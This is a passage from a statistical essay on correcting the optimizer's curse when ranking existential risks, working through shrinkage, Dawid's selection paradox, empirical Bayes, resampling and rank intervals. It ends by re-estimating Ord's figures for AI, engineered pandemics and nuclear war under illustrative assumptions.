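Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a competition on forecasting AI, argues the other way. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6%, but he says "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He prefers to report that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That reasonably describes the world we are probably in, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to spend, because the losses are concentrated in the less likely worlds where the risk is high.

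Bates's argument does point to a practical weakness of the mean, which depends heavily on the part of the distribution that analysts know least about. If τ were 1.5 in the example, the speculative threat's corrected median would rise from 0.04% to 0.1%, and its corrected mean would rise from 0.26% to about 1.3%, which is higher than the original estimate. Anyone who reports a corrected mean should therefore also give the median and show how both change with τ.

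### When the correction changes the order

With a common prior and equal error spreads, every threat has the same w, so the correction preserves the order. Unequal error spreads can reverse it. On the log scale, a threat with estimate V₁ and weight w₁ falls behind one with a lower estimate V₂ and weight w₂ when:

w₁(V₁ − m) < w₂(V₂ − m)

The next table uses the same prior as before, with a much higher estimate for the speculative threat:

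| Threat | Estimate | Corrected median | Corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculative, σ = 1.5 | 10% | 0.08% | 0.5% |
| Grounded, σ = 0.5 | 1% | 0.40% | 0.68% |
| Grounded, σ = 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.23% | 0.39% |

The speculative threat falls behind a grounded threat with an estimate ten times lower. It would need an estimate of roughly 25% to rank above that threat by the mean, and no estimate up to 100% would be enough by the median. The speculative threat ranks above the grounded threat at 0.5% by the mean but below it by the median, so the order can depend on which average is used.

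The correction raises estimates that fall below the centre of the prior, and it raises the more uncertain ones further. If the grounded and the speculative threat both had estimates of 1 in a million, a hundredth of the prior's centre, the grounded one would rise to about 2.5 in a million and the speculative one to about 24 in a million. Poorly supported claims of extreme safety therefore deserve as much suspicion as those of danger.

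This assumes the analyst knows each threat's error spread. When nobody can tell the reliable estimates from the unreliable ones, a very high estimate can indicate a lower true risk than a moderately high one. Denrell and Liu (2012) showed this for people's performance and ability in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) explains the mechanism. In some settings early success breeds further success, so early luck can overwhelm merit. The most extreme results tend to come from those settings, so the very top performers can have less merit than people who did slightly less well. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) found, relatedly, that the average skill of those who survive selection first rises and eventually falls, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

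Threat estimates can behave in the same way. Suppose the prior is the same, but half of all estimates have an error spread of 0.5, the other half have a spread of 2, and we can't tell which are which. An estimate of 1% has about a 38% chance of being one of the reliable ones, but an estimate of 10% has only a 12% chance, because reliable estimates rarely land so far from the centre of the prior. The corrected value, averaged on the log scale, is 0.071% for the estimate of 1% and 0.065% for the estimate of 10%, so the typical true value is slightly lower for the higher estimate. The corrected mean still rises, from about 0.4% to 0.8%, so a funder who goes by expected losses would still put the 10% threat first. In Denrell and Liu's case, by contrast, expected ability itself falls at the highest levels of performance.

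### Does coming first matter?

As in the calculation for titotal's model, the formula does not use a threat's rank. The statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to this in a 1994 paper on what others now call Dawid's selection paradox. Conventional statistics requires an adjustment when someone picks out the largest result and draws conclusions about it, but Bayesian statistics, which combines data with a prior, seems not to.

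The estimates determine which threat ranks first, so anyone who has already taken account of all the estimates learns nothing more from the ranking. If the prior treats the true values as independent, and the errors are independent too, only the top-ranked threat's own estimate carries information about it.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, checked this with a simulation of drug tests. In each run he drew ten true effects from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and added errors with a variance of 4, so w should be 0.2. He kept one drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the highest result in another 500. The top-ranked drugs had higher results and, on average, larger true effects. But the slope relating true effects to results was 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the top-ranked ones, a difference Senn attributes to chance. A drug with a given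 result therefore had the same expected effect whether or not it had ranked first.

Senn explains that a fully specified prior already contains the information of an enormous comparison group. Knowing the centre, spread and shape of the distribution is as informative as having seen thousands of true values, so the other nine drugs in the experiment add nothing useful.

A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser 2011) posted an example that makes the same point with gold coins. One box holds exactly 50 coins. Nine others carry labels with large random errors, and the highest label reads 60. Each of the nine actually holds 45 coins, so a buyer who trusts that label gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. A buyer who already knew that such boxes usually hold about 45 coins could dismiss the 60 without looking at any other box, and one who didn't know could estimate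 the usual number from the nine labels, which average about 49.

#### The auction analogy

titotal's claim that coming first is itself evidence of overestimation relies on a comparison with auctions. But the losing bids at an auction concern the same prize, so the winner can learn from them, whereas a low estimate for supervolcanoes is not an opinion about AI.

The auction comparison does apply when several people estimate one threat and only the highest figure becomes known. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, gives the equivalent case for drugs. If an experimenter splits 200 measurements of one drug into ten groups and reports only the best group's average, a Bayesian must allow for the selection, because the nine unreported averages concern the same drug. A Bayesian must also allow for it when a newspaper quotes only the highest of ten estimates for one threat. Suppose that estimate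 is 1%, the errors are independent, σ = 1 and the prior is the same as before. The ordinary formula then gives a corrected median of 0.1%, but allowing for the nine lower estimates gives about 0.025%.

titotal's claim also has some force when the analyst is unsure of the prior itself. Senn (2008) shows that the paradox depends on treating the true values as independent. He replaces that assumption with a prior in two layers, in which the drugs belong to a class and nobody knows the class average in advance. The other results then matter, because they help to locate that average. In his example, one drug scores 3, the others average 1, and the prior centre is 0. Treating the drugs as independent gives a corrected value of 2. If all the drugs in a class have the same true effect, the corrected value drops to about 1.3 with five drugs and to about 1.0 with a hundred. If the drugs differ a lot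 within their class, it can end up slightly above 2, because an average of 1 for the others suggests an unusually good class.

Even here, whether an estimate came first is irrelevant once the analyst knows the values of the others, as Senn points out for drugs. Someone who knows only that a threat was estimated at 1% and ranked first of a hundred can still infer that the other 99 estimates were lower, and may reasonably lower their estimate of a typical threat's risk. This inference is the part of titotal's claim that is correct, and it justifies changing m by an amount that depends on how unsure the analyst was about m to begin with.

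Later work broadly agrees with Senn. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) reviews three investigations of the paradox, including Dawid's and Senn's, and reports that all three trace it to priors that treat the parameters as independent. In *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, Harville (2022) considers data that the analyst sees only if they pass a filter, and proposes using the distribution that applies after the filter. According to the 2025 review, he also shows that this amounts to using a different prior.

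The paradox therefore still leaves the analyst with the problem of choosing the right prior. An analyst who has it can skip the search for dismissed candidates such as grey goo. But if the pool from which the threat came included ninety ideas that nobody took seriously, the prior has to reflect them. In a comment relayed beneath Senn's 2013 post, Dawid warned that selection can enormously increase the sensitivity of the result to the choice of prior, and that a convenient choice can lead to conclusions "you simply should not believe". Selection has this effect because it picks out extreme estimates, which lie far from the centre of the prior and are therefore corrected the most.

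### Choosing the prior

For a speculative threat, the prior usually matters more than the estimate. With σ = 1.5 and τ = 1, raising the estimate by one order of magnitude raises the corrected median by 0.31 orders, while raising m by the same amount raises it by 0.69. For a grounded threat with σ = 0.5, the figures are 0.8 for the estimate and 0.2 for m.

Analysts usually estimate m from a reference class, a group of cases that resemble the threat. One candidate is the record of natural extinction. Humanity has survived about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards had posed a total extinction risk of 0.15% per century, the chance of surviving that long would have been only about 5%. Mammal species typically last roughly a million years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.01% per century. A prior based on this record would be centred at 1 in 10,000 per century or lower, and lower still for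 any single hazard.

The record provides little evidence about the risks from new technologies, however. Bostrom argued in 2002 that, apart from a comet or asteroid impact, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. He counted the first atomic bomb test as the first man-made existential risk. On this view, nearly all of the 2,000 centuries passed before the threats at the top of today's lists existed. The record also covers only extinction, so it provides no evidence about the risk of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive.

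Past fears about technology are a closer match. People have worried about an atomic explosion igniting the atmosphere, about particle colliders and about grey goo, and none of these disasters has happened. But a short list of false alarms, like a safe century, is weak evidence about small probabilities. Ten such fears would be only about 1.1 times as likely to all prove false if each had a 0.01% chance of coming true as if each had a 1% chance. Observer selection weakens the evidence further.

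It would be more useful to ask how estimates of past risks changed once people analysed the risks properly. This would compare early estimates with something close to true values in Smith and Winkler's sense. If early estimates had typically fallen by a factor of a hundred after thorough study, that would justify a similar cut to a new estimate. But the comparison requires early numbers, and people such as Turing and Good never gave any.

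The remaining candidate is the other threats on the list, which can also supply a numerical estimate of m and τ. Their estimates contain errors too, and the published ones have already survived one round of selection. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens have a middle value of 0.074%. A list that included every idea somebody once considered would have a much lower centre. The table applies three possible centres to an estimate of 1%, with τ at 1 throughout:

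| Centre of the prior | Possible basis | Corrected median, σ = 0.5 | Corrected median, σ = 1.5 | Corrected mean, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | A long list, mostly of dismissed ideas | 0.16% | 0.0017% | 0.011% |
| 1 in 10,000 | A typical mammal species | 0.40% | 0.041% | 0.26% |
| 0.074% | Threats that forecasters take seriously | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.95% |

The corrected median varies less than fourfold between these priors for the grounded threat, but almost a hundredfold for the speculative one. People who disagree about AI will tend to disagree about the reference class for the same reasons. Someone who sees AI as one more alarming technology will choose a prior with a low centre, while someone who sees it as the arrival of a more capable species will say that none of these classes fits.

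Even a very wide prior involves strong assumptions. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, notes that a prior can be vague about the quantity in question while being "infinitely informative" about its own shape. To justify a bell curve for drug effects from data alone, a statistician would need dozens of true effects, and perhaps thousands, but we have no true values for existential risks.

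An analyst can check a prior by multiplying its mean by the number of threats. With m at 1 in 10,000 and τ at 1, the mean is about 0.14%, so ten threats would carry a total risk of about 1.4%. Widening τ to 1.5 raises the mean to about 0.8% and the total to about 8%, although the typical threat is no more dangerous. If the analyst finds either total absurdly high or low, the prior that produced it doesn't match what they believe.

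### The dispute over intuitive priors

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for strong adjustment in 2011, in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)*. He was writing about donors who estimate the value of each cause by multiplying rough guesses, then give to the cause with the highest estimate. He argued that every such estimate needs to be adjusted toward a prior, and that most people who try this adjust far too little, even when they think they are being conservative. He generally preferred strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more.

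The formula supports him most clearly when larger claims rest on weaker evidence. Suppose an estimate's error spread is as large as its distance from the centre of the prior, again with m at 1 in 10,000 and τ at 1. The corrected median is then 0.032% for an estimate of 0.1%, 0.025% for an estimate of 1%, and 0.020% for an estimate of 10%, so it falls as the estimate rises.

Karnofsky did not think people could usually make the correction with an explicit calculation. He believed his mind drew on far more past cases than he could list, so a prior based only on the ones he could name and justify might be much worse. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let others challenge it.

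*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) rejects this approach. Its author, Chris Smith, worked as an analyst at GiveWell for about two and a half years, mostly as the lead on its cost-effectiveness models. He accepts that Smith and Winkler's correction may work very well for an organisation with long records of both predicted and actual results, but no such records exist for most of the causes that effective altruists compare. He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from the writer David Chapman for a solution that replaces a hard problem with a harder one. Finding the true distribution of all comparable quantities may be harder than correcting the one uncertain estimate it is needed for.

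Chris Smith also doubts that every state of mind contains a prior. "A state of ignorance is not a probability distribution," he writes. He imagines asking a group of atheists how likely it is that an all-powerful god exists, and expects answers such as 10%, 1% and 0.001%. These all mean "unlikely", but they would lead to very different decisions if someone put them into a formula. When he estimates the chance that anyone will emulate a whole brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and then 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He says he would have the same trouble with other events, including superhuman AI and human extinction from a pandemic.

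Chris Smith argues, against Karnofsky, that anyone who can describe a prior can also calculate the adjustment. If Karnofsky cannot, then perhaps he does not have a prior and is giving a mathematical name to ordinary critical judgement. Smith thinks the name makes people overconfident in the result. He would prefer that people compare several models and distrust options that look good under only one.

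The main reply is that informal judgement also needs a starting point. Suppose a critic reads an estimate of 10% for AI and thinks the truth is probably nearer 1%. If the critic accepts σ = 1.5 and τ = 1, that cut implies a prior centred on about 0.36%. The same prior would reduce a speculative estimate of 1% for some other threat only to about 0.5%. A critic who would cut it to 0.1% is treating the two threats differently and should be able to explain why. Writing down the prior makes the inconsistency visible, even when nobody can show that the prior is correct.

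Using several models does not avoid selection bias either. If an analyst picks the threat that ranks high under the most models, chance will have raised that threat's count, so the count will tend to overstate how much the models agree.

These replies show that a sceptic cannot avoid assumptions, but not that any particular prior deserves trust, which was Chris Smith's main concern. GiveWell replied to his post that it had spent time looking for a way to adjust its models for the curse and had found nothing promising. His objection is strongest against a single corrected figure without a range, such as 0.041% for a speculative threat. It has much less force against a table of results under several priors, because the spread of the results shows the ignorance he is worried about. If one threat stays ahead under every prior that informed people would defend, the ranking does not depend on settling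 the dispute.

### Signs of a bad correction

Double discounting is probably the easiest mistake to make with published estimates. The formula assumes that V is a raw estimate, but a careful forecaster may have already allowed for how unlikely extinction is in general. titotal suggests that someone might first think of 20% and then report 5% out of modesty. Correcting the speculative estimate of 1% once gives 0.041%, and correcting it again would lower it to about 0.015% without any new evidence. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of some deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence rests mostly on one experiment, and titotal warns that also correcting for the optimizer's curse would count the same doubt twice. An analyst should therefore find out what a forecaster believed before studying the threat, and how far the published number already reflects that belief.

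A single prior is a poor fit for threats that have little in common. Suppose an astronomer puts the risk from asteroids at 1 in a million, with the error spread of 0.63 from the earlier example. A common prior centred on 1 in 10,000 would raise the estimate to almost 4 in a million because of assumptions about unrelated threats. Natural hazards and new technologies therefore need separate priors. The analyst should group the threats before looking at the results, since a separate prior for every threat would allow almost any ranking.

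A correction is also suspect if it lowers high estimates without raising low ones. If three threats have estimates of 1%, 0.01% and 0.0001%, the prior is centred on 0.01%, and σ equals τ, then the corrected medians are 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. The highest estimate falls by a factor of ten and the lowest rises by the same factor, so an analyst who corrects only the top of the list would leave the lowest estimate at a tenth of its corrected value. titotal accepts this consequence of his argument and writes that some threats are probably vastly underestimated, although he expects them to be unlikely in absolute terms.

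## Corrections that use a second set of estimates or the whole list

Statisticians have several ways to correct the top estimate in a ranking without choosing a prior by hand. They developed these methods mostly for settings such as clinical trials, website experiments and school league tables, where each option may have hundreds or thousands of measurements. But a list of existential risks has perhaps ten entries, nobody can repeat the measurements, and the spread of each estimate's error is itself a guess.

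### Estimating the prior from the list

Empirical Bayes uses the same shrinkage formula, but takes the centre and spread of the prior from the estimates. The centre is their average. The estimates differ partly because the true values differ and partly because of errors, so their variance should be about τ² + σ². Subtracting σ² gives an estimate of τ².

The statisticians Willard James and Charles Stein published a related correction in 1961. Let S be the sum of the squared distances of the n estimates from their average. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, S/(τ² + σ²) follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of such a quantity averages 1/(n − 3), so (n − 3)/S equals 1/(τ² + σ²) on average. The shrinkage weight is 1 − σ²/(τ² + σ²), which gives:

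estimated w = 1 − (n − 3)σ²/S, or zero if this is negative

Suppose ten threats have estimates running from 10% down to about 0.0003% in steps of half an order of magnitude. On the log scale they run from −1 to −5.5 and average −3.25, and S is 20.6. If σ is 1, then w = 1 − 7/20.6 = 0.66. The top estimate moves to −3.25 + 0.66 × 2.25 = −1.76, which is a corrected median of 1.7%.

When there are at least four threats and their estimates have equal, known error spreads, this correction lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. But it can make the estimate for a single threat worse if that threat really is far more dangerous than the rest.

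A more general formula drops the assumption that the true values follow a bell curve. Let f(V) be the density of the estimates, errors included. It is a mixture of bell curves, one for each possible true value μ, and the slope of each curve at V is its height times (μ − V)/σ². Adding up the slopes gives:

f′(V) = f(V) × (E[μ | V] − V) / σ²

Rearranging this gives the average true value behind an estimate of V:

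E[μ | V] = V + σ² × f′(V)/f(V)

In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) call this Tweedie's formula, after M. C. K. Tweedie, whom Herbert Robbins credited with it in 1956. If f is a bell curve, f′(V)/f(V) is −(V − m)/(τ² + σ²), and the result is ordinary shrinkage. In titotal's power-law model, well above the floor, f falls by the same proportion with each equal increase in V. The formula therefore lowers every estimate in that range by the same number of orders of magnitude, 2.303 × (α − 1) × σ², which matches the direct calculation.

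Tweedie's formula depends on the slope of f at the top of the list, where there are the fewest estimates. Thousands of estimates are enough to measure that slope, but ten are too few. Gu and Koenker instead estimate the whole distribution of true values. They assume nothing about its shape and choose the distribution that makes the observed estimates most probable.

An example from Robbins shows what a long list can reveal. Every true value is either +1 or −1, and σ is 1. For a single estimate with no other information, the natural guess is +1 if the estimate is positive. But if the whole list shows that only a tenth of the true values are +1, the best rule is to guess +1 only for estimates above 1.1, so the guess for an estimate of 0.8 becomes −1.

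These methods work well when there are plenty of comparable cases. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested them on 167 real experiments, each with a replication. Ordinary shrinkage reduced average error by 12% compared with the raw estimates, and a version that let the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%.

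### Splitting or resampling the data

Sample splitting divides the data at random into two halves. The analyst picks the option with the highest average in one half and reports that option's average in the other. Errors in the second half did not affect the choice, so the reported figure is unbiased.

Choosing with only half the data is less reliable. If two options truly differ by 1.5 times the full-data standard error of their estimated difference, the choice would be wrong about 7% of the time with the full data and 14% with half.

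Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two results. This uses the data more efficiently, but the selected option may differ between the halves. The average then measures how well the selection procedure performs and may not apply to any single option.

The bootstrap keeps the data together and simulates the selection:

1. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original one, at random and with replacement.
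2. Find the option with the highest average in the new data, and subtract that option's average in the original data.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times, average the differences, and subtract the result from the winning estimate.

The basic bootstrap treats the original averages as the true values, so it corrects too little when options are close. Noise spreads the averages further apart than the true values, which makes the options less close in the simulation than in reality. For two equally good options, the inflation is 0.56σ, but the basic bootstrap removes only about 0.40σ on average. Modified versions draw smaller samples or treat near-ties as exact ties. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the results depended heavily on such settings, and drawing very small samples could make the corrected estimate too low.

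### Conditioning on coming first

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the fact that a winning estimate V₁ must be higher than the runner-up V₂. If the errors are independent, the possible values of V₁ follow a bell curve with everything below V₂ cut off. Their corrected value is the μ that would make the observed V₁ the median of this truncated curve. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the equation is:

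Q((V₁ − μ)/σ) = ½ × Q((V₂ − μ)/σ)

Solving this for a top estimate of 10%, with σ at one order of magnitude, shows how much the runner-up matters:

| Runner-up's estimate | Corrected value for the top threat |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.3% |
| 3.2% | 0.85% |
| 8% | about 9 in a billion |

The last result is absurd as an estimate of a risk, but it follows from the method. A threat with a tiny true probability could rank above the runner-up only through an enormous error, and its lead would then probably be narrow. A narrow lead is therefore compatible with a very low true value. The confidence intervals also become extremely wide when the lead is narrow.

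Andrews and colleagues limit the size of the correction with a hybrid method. They build an interval around every estimate, wide enough that all the intervals are very likely to contain their true values at once, and require the corrected value to lie within the winner's interval. With ten options and a 99.5% chance that all the intervals contain their true values, the corrected value can be at most about 3.5σ below the estimate. The last row of the table would then give about 0.005%.

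In an experiment on charitable giving, their corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the lower end of the conventional confidence interval. They also tested empirical Bayes in simulations based on American neighbourhoods, where it reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, because the true values did not follow the bell curve it assumes. *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) extends the corrections to other ranks, including the lowest.

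Conditional methods do not require a prior, but they do require knowledge of how the errors are distributed. *Inference on Winners* assumes normally distributed errors with known variances and correlations, or enough data to estimate them. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) shows that conditional intervals can miss the true value too often when the errors are only approximately normal. For threats, the guess at σ matters even more. If σ in the middle row of the table were 1.5 instead of 1, the corrected value would fall from 0.85% to 0.018%.

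### No correction wins on every measure

Berman and colleagues compared these methods in simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 participants. They varied the true difference between the options from zero to one standard deviation of individual outcomes, and ran each combination 20,000 times. They judged the methods on seven targets. Six were the average error, the squared error and the reliability of confidence intervals, each measured against both the selected option's true value and the truly best option's value. The seventh was regret, the loss from picking the wrong option.

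No method came first on all seven. These are their recommendations for average error and regret:

| True difference, in standard deviations | Error relative to the selected option | Error relative to the truly best option | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Choice makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |

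Cross-fitting removes bias but makes the estimate more variable, so it does less well on squared error. Empirical Bayes often did better on that measure when differences were small. For confidence intervals, the authors propose a new method that uses different cut-offs depending on whether the options appear to be tied, and it was reliable across their simulations.

They also simulated a commercial testing platform with two to ten options, 5,700 visitors, and no true effect for 82% of the options. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few options. Shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of options grew, and choosing by the uncorrected estimates still gave the lowest regret.

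With 20 to 100 participants, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations is about two to four times the standard error of the estimated difference. The leading threats on a list are rarely separated that clearly, so they fall in the range where correction matters most.

The advice on regret is also limited because Berman and colleagues mostly gave each option the same number of participants, so the estimates had similar errors. Estimates for grounded and speculative threats have different errors, so an uncorrected ranking can still put the wrong threat first, for the reasons given earlier.

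### Ten threats and guessed errors

Ten estimates, as in the James–Stein example, give little information about the prior, even if σ is known to be exactly 1. The estimates in that example have a variance of 2.29, and the 95% confidence interval for the underlying variance τ² + σ² runs from 1.08 to 7.64. Subtracting σ² and taking the square root puts τ between 0.29 and 2.6 orders of magnitude. An estimate of 10% would shrink to 0.08% with the smallest τ in that range and to 5% with the largest. With a hundred estimates of the same variance, the result would range only from about 0.5% to 1.9%.

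Sometimes a short list gives no usable estimate of τ. Even if τ and σ were both 1, about one in eight lists of ten threats would have a variance below σ². Subtracting σ² would then give a negative number, so the analyst would set τ to zero and assign every threat the same corrected value. Using separate priors for natural hazards and new technologies makes this more likely, because each prior is based on only about five estimates.

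The analyst also has to guess σ and can't check the guess against the list, which shows only the combined spread of true differences and errors. Under the James–Stein formula, the top estimate of 10% becomes 1.7% if σ is 1, but 0.19% if σ is 1.5. If σ is 2, the weight on each threat's own estimate is zero and all ten threats move to 0.056%. With empirical Bayes, the analyst chooses σ instead of τ, and for a list this short the choice matters just as much.

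An analyst who resampled forecasters in place of experimental participants would still have to guess σ, because every resample would contain the errors that the forecasters share. If a hundred people's answers had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the bootstrap standard error of their average would be only about 0.15 orders of magnitude, however large the shared error.

### Asking a second panel

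The most usable of these methods for existential risk is a form of sample splitting that divides people instead of measurements. One panel's answers pick the top threat, and a second panel supplies the estimate for it. Here are invented answers from two panels:

| Threat | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| B | 1.5% | 2% | 1.7% |
| C | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
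| D | 0.0002% | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |

If the analyst decided beforehand that panel 1 would choose the top threat, threat A comes first and the figure to report is panel 2's 0.6%, not 4%. If panel 2 was to choose instead, threat B comes first and the figure is panel 1's 1.5%. Averaging the two figures on the log scale, as in cross-fitting, gives about 0.9%. This average describes a typical threat that one panel ranks first and is not an estimate for either A or B.

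The last column averages both panels' answers on the log scale, and B ranks first. This ranking is a better guide to which threat is greatest because it uses all the answers. But B's 1.7% is again the highest of several estimates, so it has the usual upward bias. An analyst could rank the threats by the combined answers and use the cross-panel figures to judge how much the top estimate is likely to be inflated.

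The second panel removes only the errors it does not share with the first. Suppose the panels share an error about each threat with a spread of 0.8, and each also has its own error with a spread of 0.6. Each panel's total spread is then 1, and the correlation between their errors is 0.8²/1² = 0.64. By the earlier rule for new estimates, the second panel's figure keeps 64% of the inflation on the log scale. If ten threats each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000, the first panel's top estimate is typically about 3.5%. The second panel's estimate for the same threat is typically about 1%, which is still ten times too high.

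Enlarging the panels does not solve this. If each panel's own error fell to 0.2, the first panel's top estimate would be about 19 times too high, and the second panel's estimate of the same risk would be about 16 times too high. Almost all of the selection bias would come from the error the panels share, so the second panel would seem to confirm the first panel's answer.

Recruiting a different sort of panel therefore helps more than recruiting a bigger one. Its members could come from other disciplines and use another method, and they should not see the first panel's answers. Superforecasters and experts differ in some of these ways, but they can still share errors, as both did about progress in AI.

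The organisers must also decide which threats to ask the second panel about. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025) show in *MUSE* that a fixed set of measurements should be spread fairly evenly to pick the best option well, but concentrated on the likely winner to estimate its value well. A second panel that only has to estimate the risk from the top threat could spend all its time on that threat. But its members would then know which threat had ranked first, and might anchor on that. Asking them about the whole list takes more effort but doesn't reveal which threat ranked first.

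### Reporting a range of ranks

When errors are large, no correction can reliably recover the true order. Gu and Koenker consider selecting the top tenth of a long list when the errors vary as much as the true values. Even someone who knows the exact distribution of true values gets slightly more than half of the selections wrong. When the true variance is five times the error variance, about 30% are still wrong.

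They also treat ranking as a decision, so the right order depends on what the ranking is for. When errors are unequal, different purposes can give different orders. The previous section compared a speculative threat estimated at 10% with a grounded threat estimated at 1%. After correction, the grounded threat is more likely to have a true probability above 1% (a 19% chance, against 10% for the speculative threat). But the speculative threat is more likely to have a true probability above 10% (a 0.6% chance, against 0.09% for the grounded threat). Anyone ranking by such chances should choose the threshold before looking at the results.

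Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, propose giving each option a range of possible ranks. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe the steps:

1. Build a confidence interval for the difference between every pair of options, making the intervals wide enough that all of them are likely to be right at once.
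2. For each option, count how many others are clearly higher (a) and how many are clearly lower (b).
3. With n options, the possible ranks run from a + 1 to n − b.

Mogstad and colleagues found that international rankings of school performance were fairly reliable at the top and bottom. A ranking of America's 50 largest commuting zones by social mobility was also informative, but much less so when they included every zone or smaller areas.

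The four threats in the panel example make six pairs. A simple, slightly cautious way to get 95% confidence for all six is to call a difference clear only if it exceeds 2.64 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two error spreads. This assumes independent errors. The table uses the combined estimates and invented error spreads:

| Threat | Combined estimate | σ | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
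| B | 1.7% | 0.8 | 1 to 3 |
| A | 1.5% | 1.2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 0.0001% | 0.6 | 4 |

The estimates for threats A and C differ by 1.2 orders of magnitude, but a difference of 3.4 would be needed to settle their order. The estimates for C and D differ by 3.0, and the difference needed is only 2.1, so D is clearly lower. Although B has the highest estimate, the analyst should report that A, B or C could be the greatest threat and that D is the least. If every error spread were twice as large, any of the four threats could hold any rank.

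In the longer list of ten threats, with σ at 1, two estimates would have to differ by about 4.5 orders of magnitude for the difference to be clear. Only the highest and lowest estimates are that far apart, so the threat with the highest estimate could have any rank from first to ninth.

One version of the method counts votes, so it needs no error spreads. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) gives ranges that are valid for a poll of any size. Suppose 14 experts name threat A as the greatest and 9 name threat B. If experts in general were equally likely to name either, A would get at least 14 of the 23 votes about 20% of the time, so this poll is too small to show which threat more experts would name. A larger poll could show that, but the experts could still be wrong about which threat is greater.

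## Comparing AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war after correction

Toby Ord's 2020 estimates make a good worked example because he made them all, for the same outcome and the same century. Shrinking them toward a prior may change their order, depending on inputs that nobody has measured.

### Correcting Ord's estimates

Suppose the errors in the estimates have a spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude for AI, 1 for engineered pandemics and 0.5 for nuclear war. Suppose also that all three threats share a prior centred on 1 in 10,000, with a spread of one order of magnitude. These numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mechanism, and other defensible choices rank a different threat first.

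| | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's estimate | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| The same on the log scale | −1.00 | −1.48 | −3.00 |
| Error spread σ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shrinkage weight w | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Corrected value, log scale | −3.08 | −2.74 | −3.20 |
| Corrected median | 0.08% | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Corrected mean | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

After correction, engineered pandemics rank first by both median and mean. The median for AI falls by a factor of about 120, and the median for nuclear war by only 1.6. AI's hundredfold lead over nuclear war shrinks to a factor of 1.3 by the median and about 5 by the mean.

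The new order is far from certain even if every input is right. The corrected distributions overlap so much that engineered pandemics have only about a 52% chance of being the greatest of the three threats. AI has about a 32% chance and nuclear war about 16%.

Ord claimed much smaller errors. In the caption to his table, he wrote that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If that is the typical error, the spread is about 0.5 orders of magnitude for every threat. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a researcher writing as MichaelA calls this surprisingly precise for the subject. He accepts that asteroid estimates rest on relevant data and fairly well-established models, but thinks that uncertainty about the order of magnitude may be appropriate for existential risks even after years of research. A reader replied that rounding to the nearest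 power of ten would produce a factor of about three. If that is what Ord meant, the caption describes how he rounded his beliefs and gives little information about how wrong they might be.

The example may also correct too much. According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, Ord starts from an initial impression of a risk's size and adjusts it according to the scientific evidence. His 10% may therefore already include a prior, in which case the example discounts it a second time.

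The scope of the 10% is also unclear. Ord labels the category "unaligned artificial intelligence" and concentrates on a system that seizes control. MichaelA points out that the label could also include people misusing obedient systems, or AI destabilising nuclear deterrence. This ambiguity matters less after correction. If Ord's estimate of the full risk from AI were 20%, the corrected median would rise by only about a quarter, because the correction keeps less than a third of any change in the estimate.

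### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time. Each cell gives the corrected median, with the corrected mean in brackets.

| Assumption | AI | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war | First by median | First by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.08% (0.5%) | 0.18% (0.7%) | 0.06% (0.1%) | Pandemics | Pandemics |
| σ = 0.5 for every threat | 2.5% (4.2%) | 1.0% (1.8%) | 0.06% (0.1%) | AI | AI |
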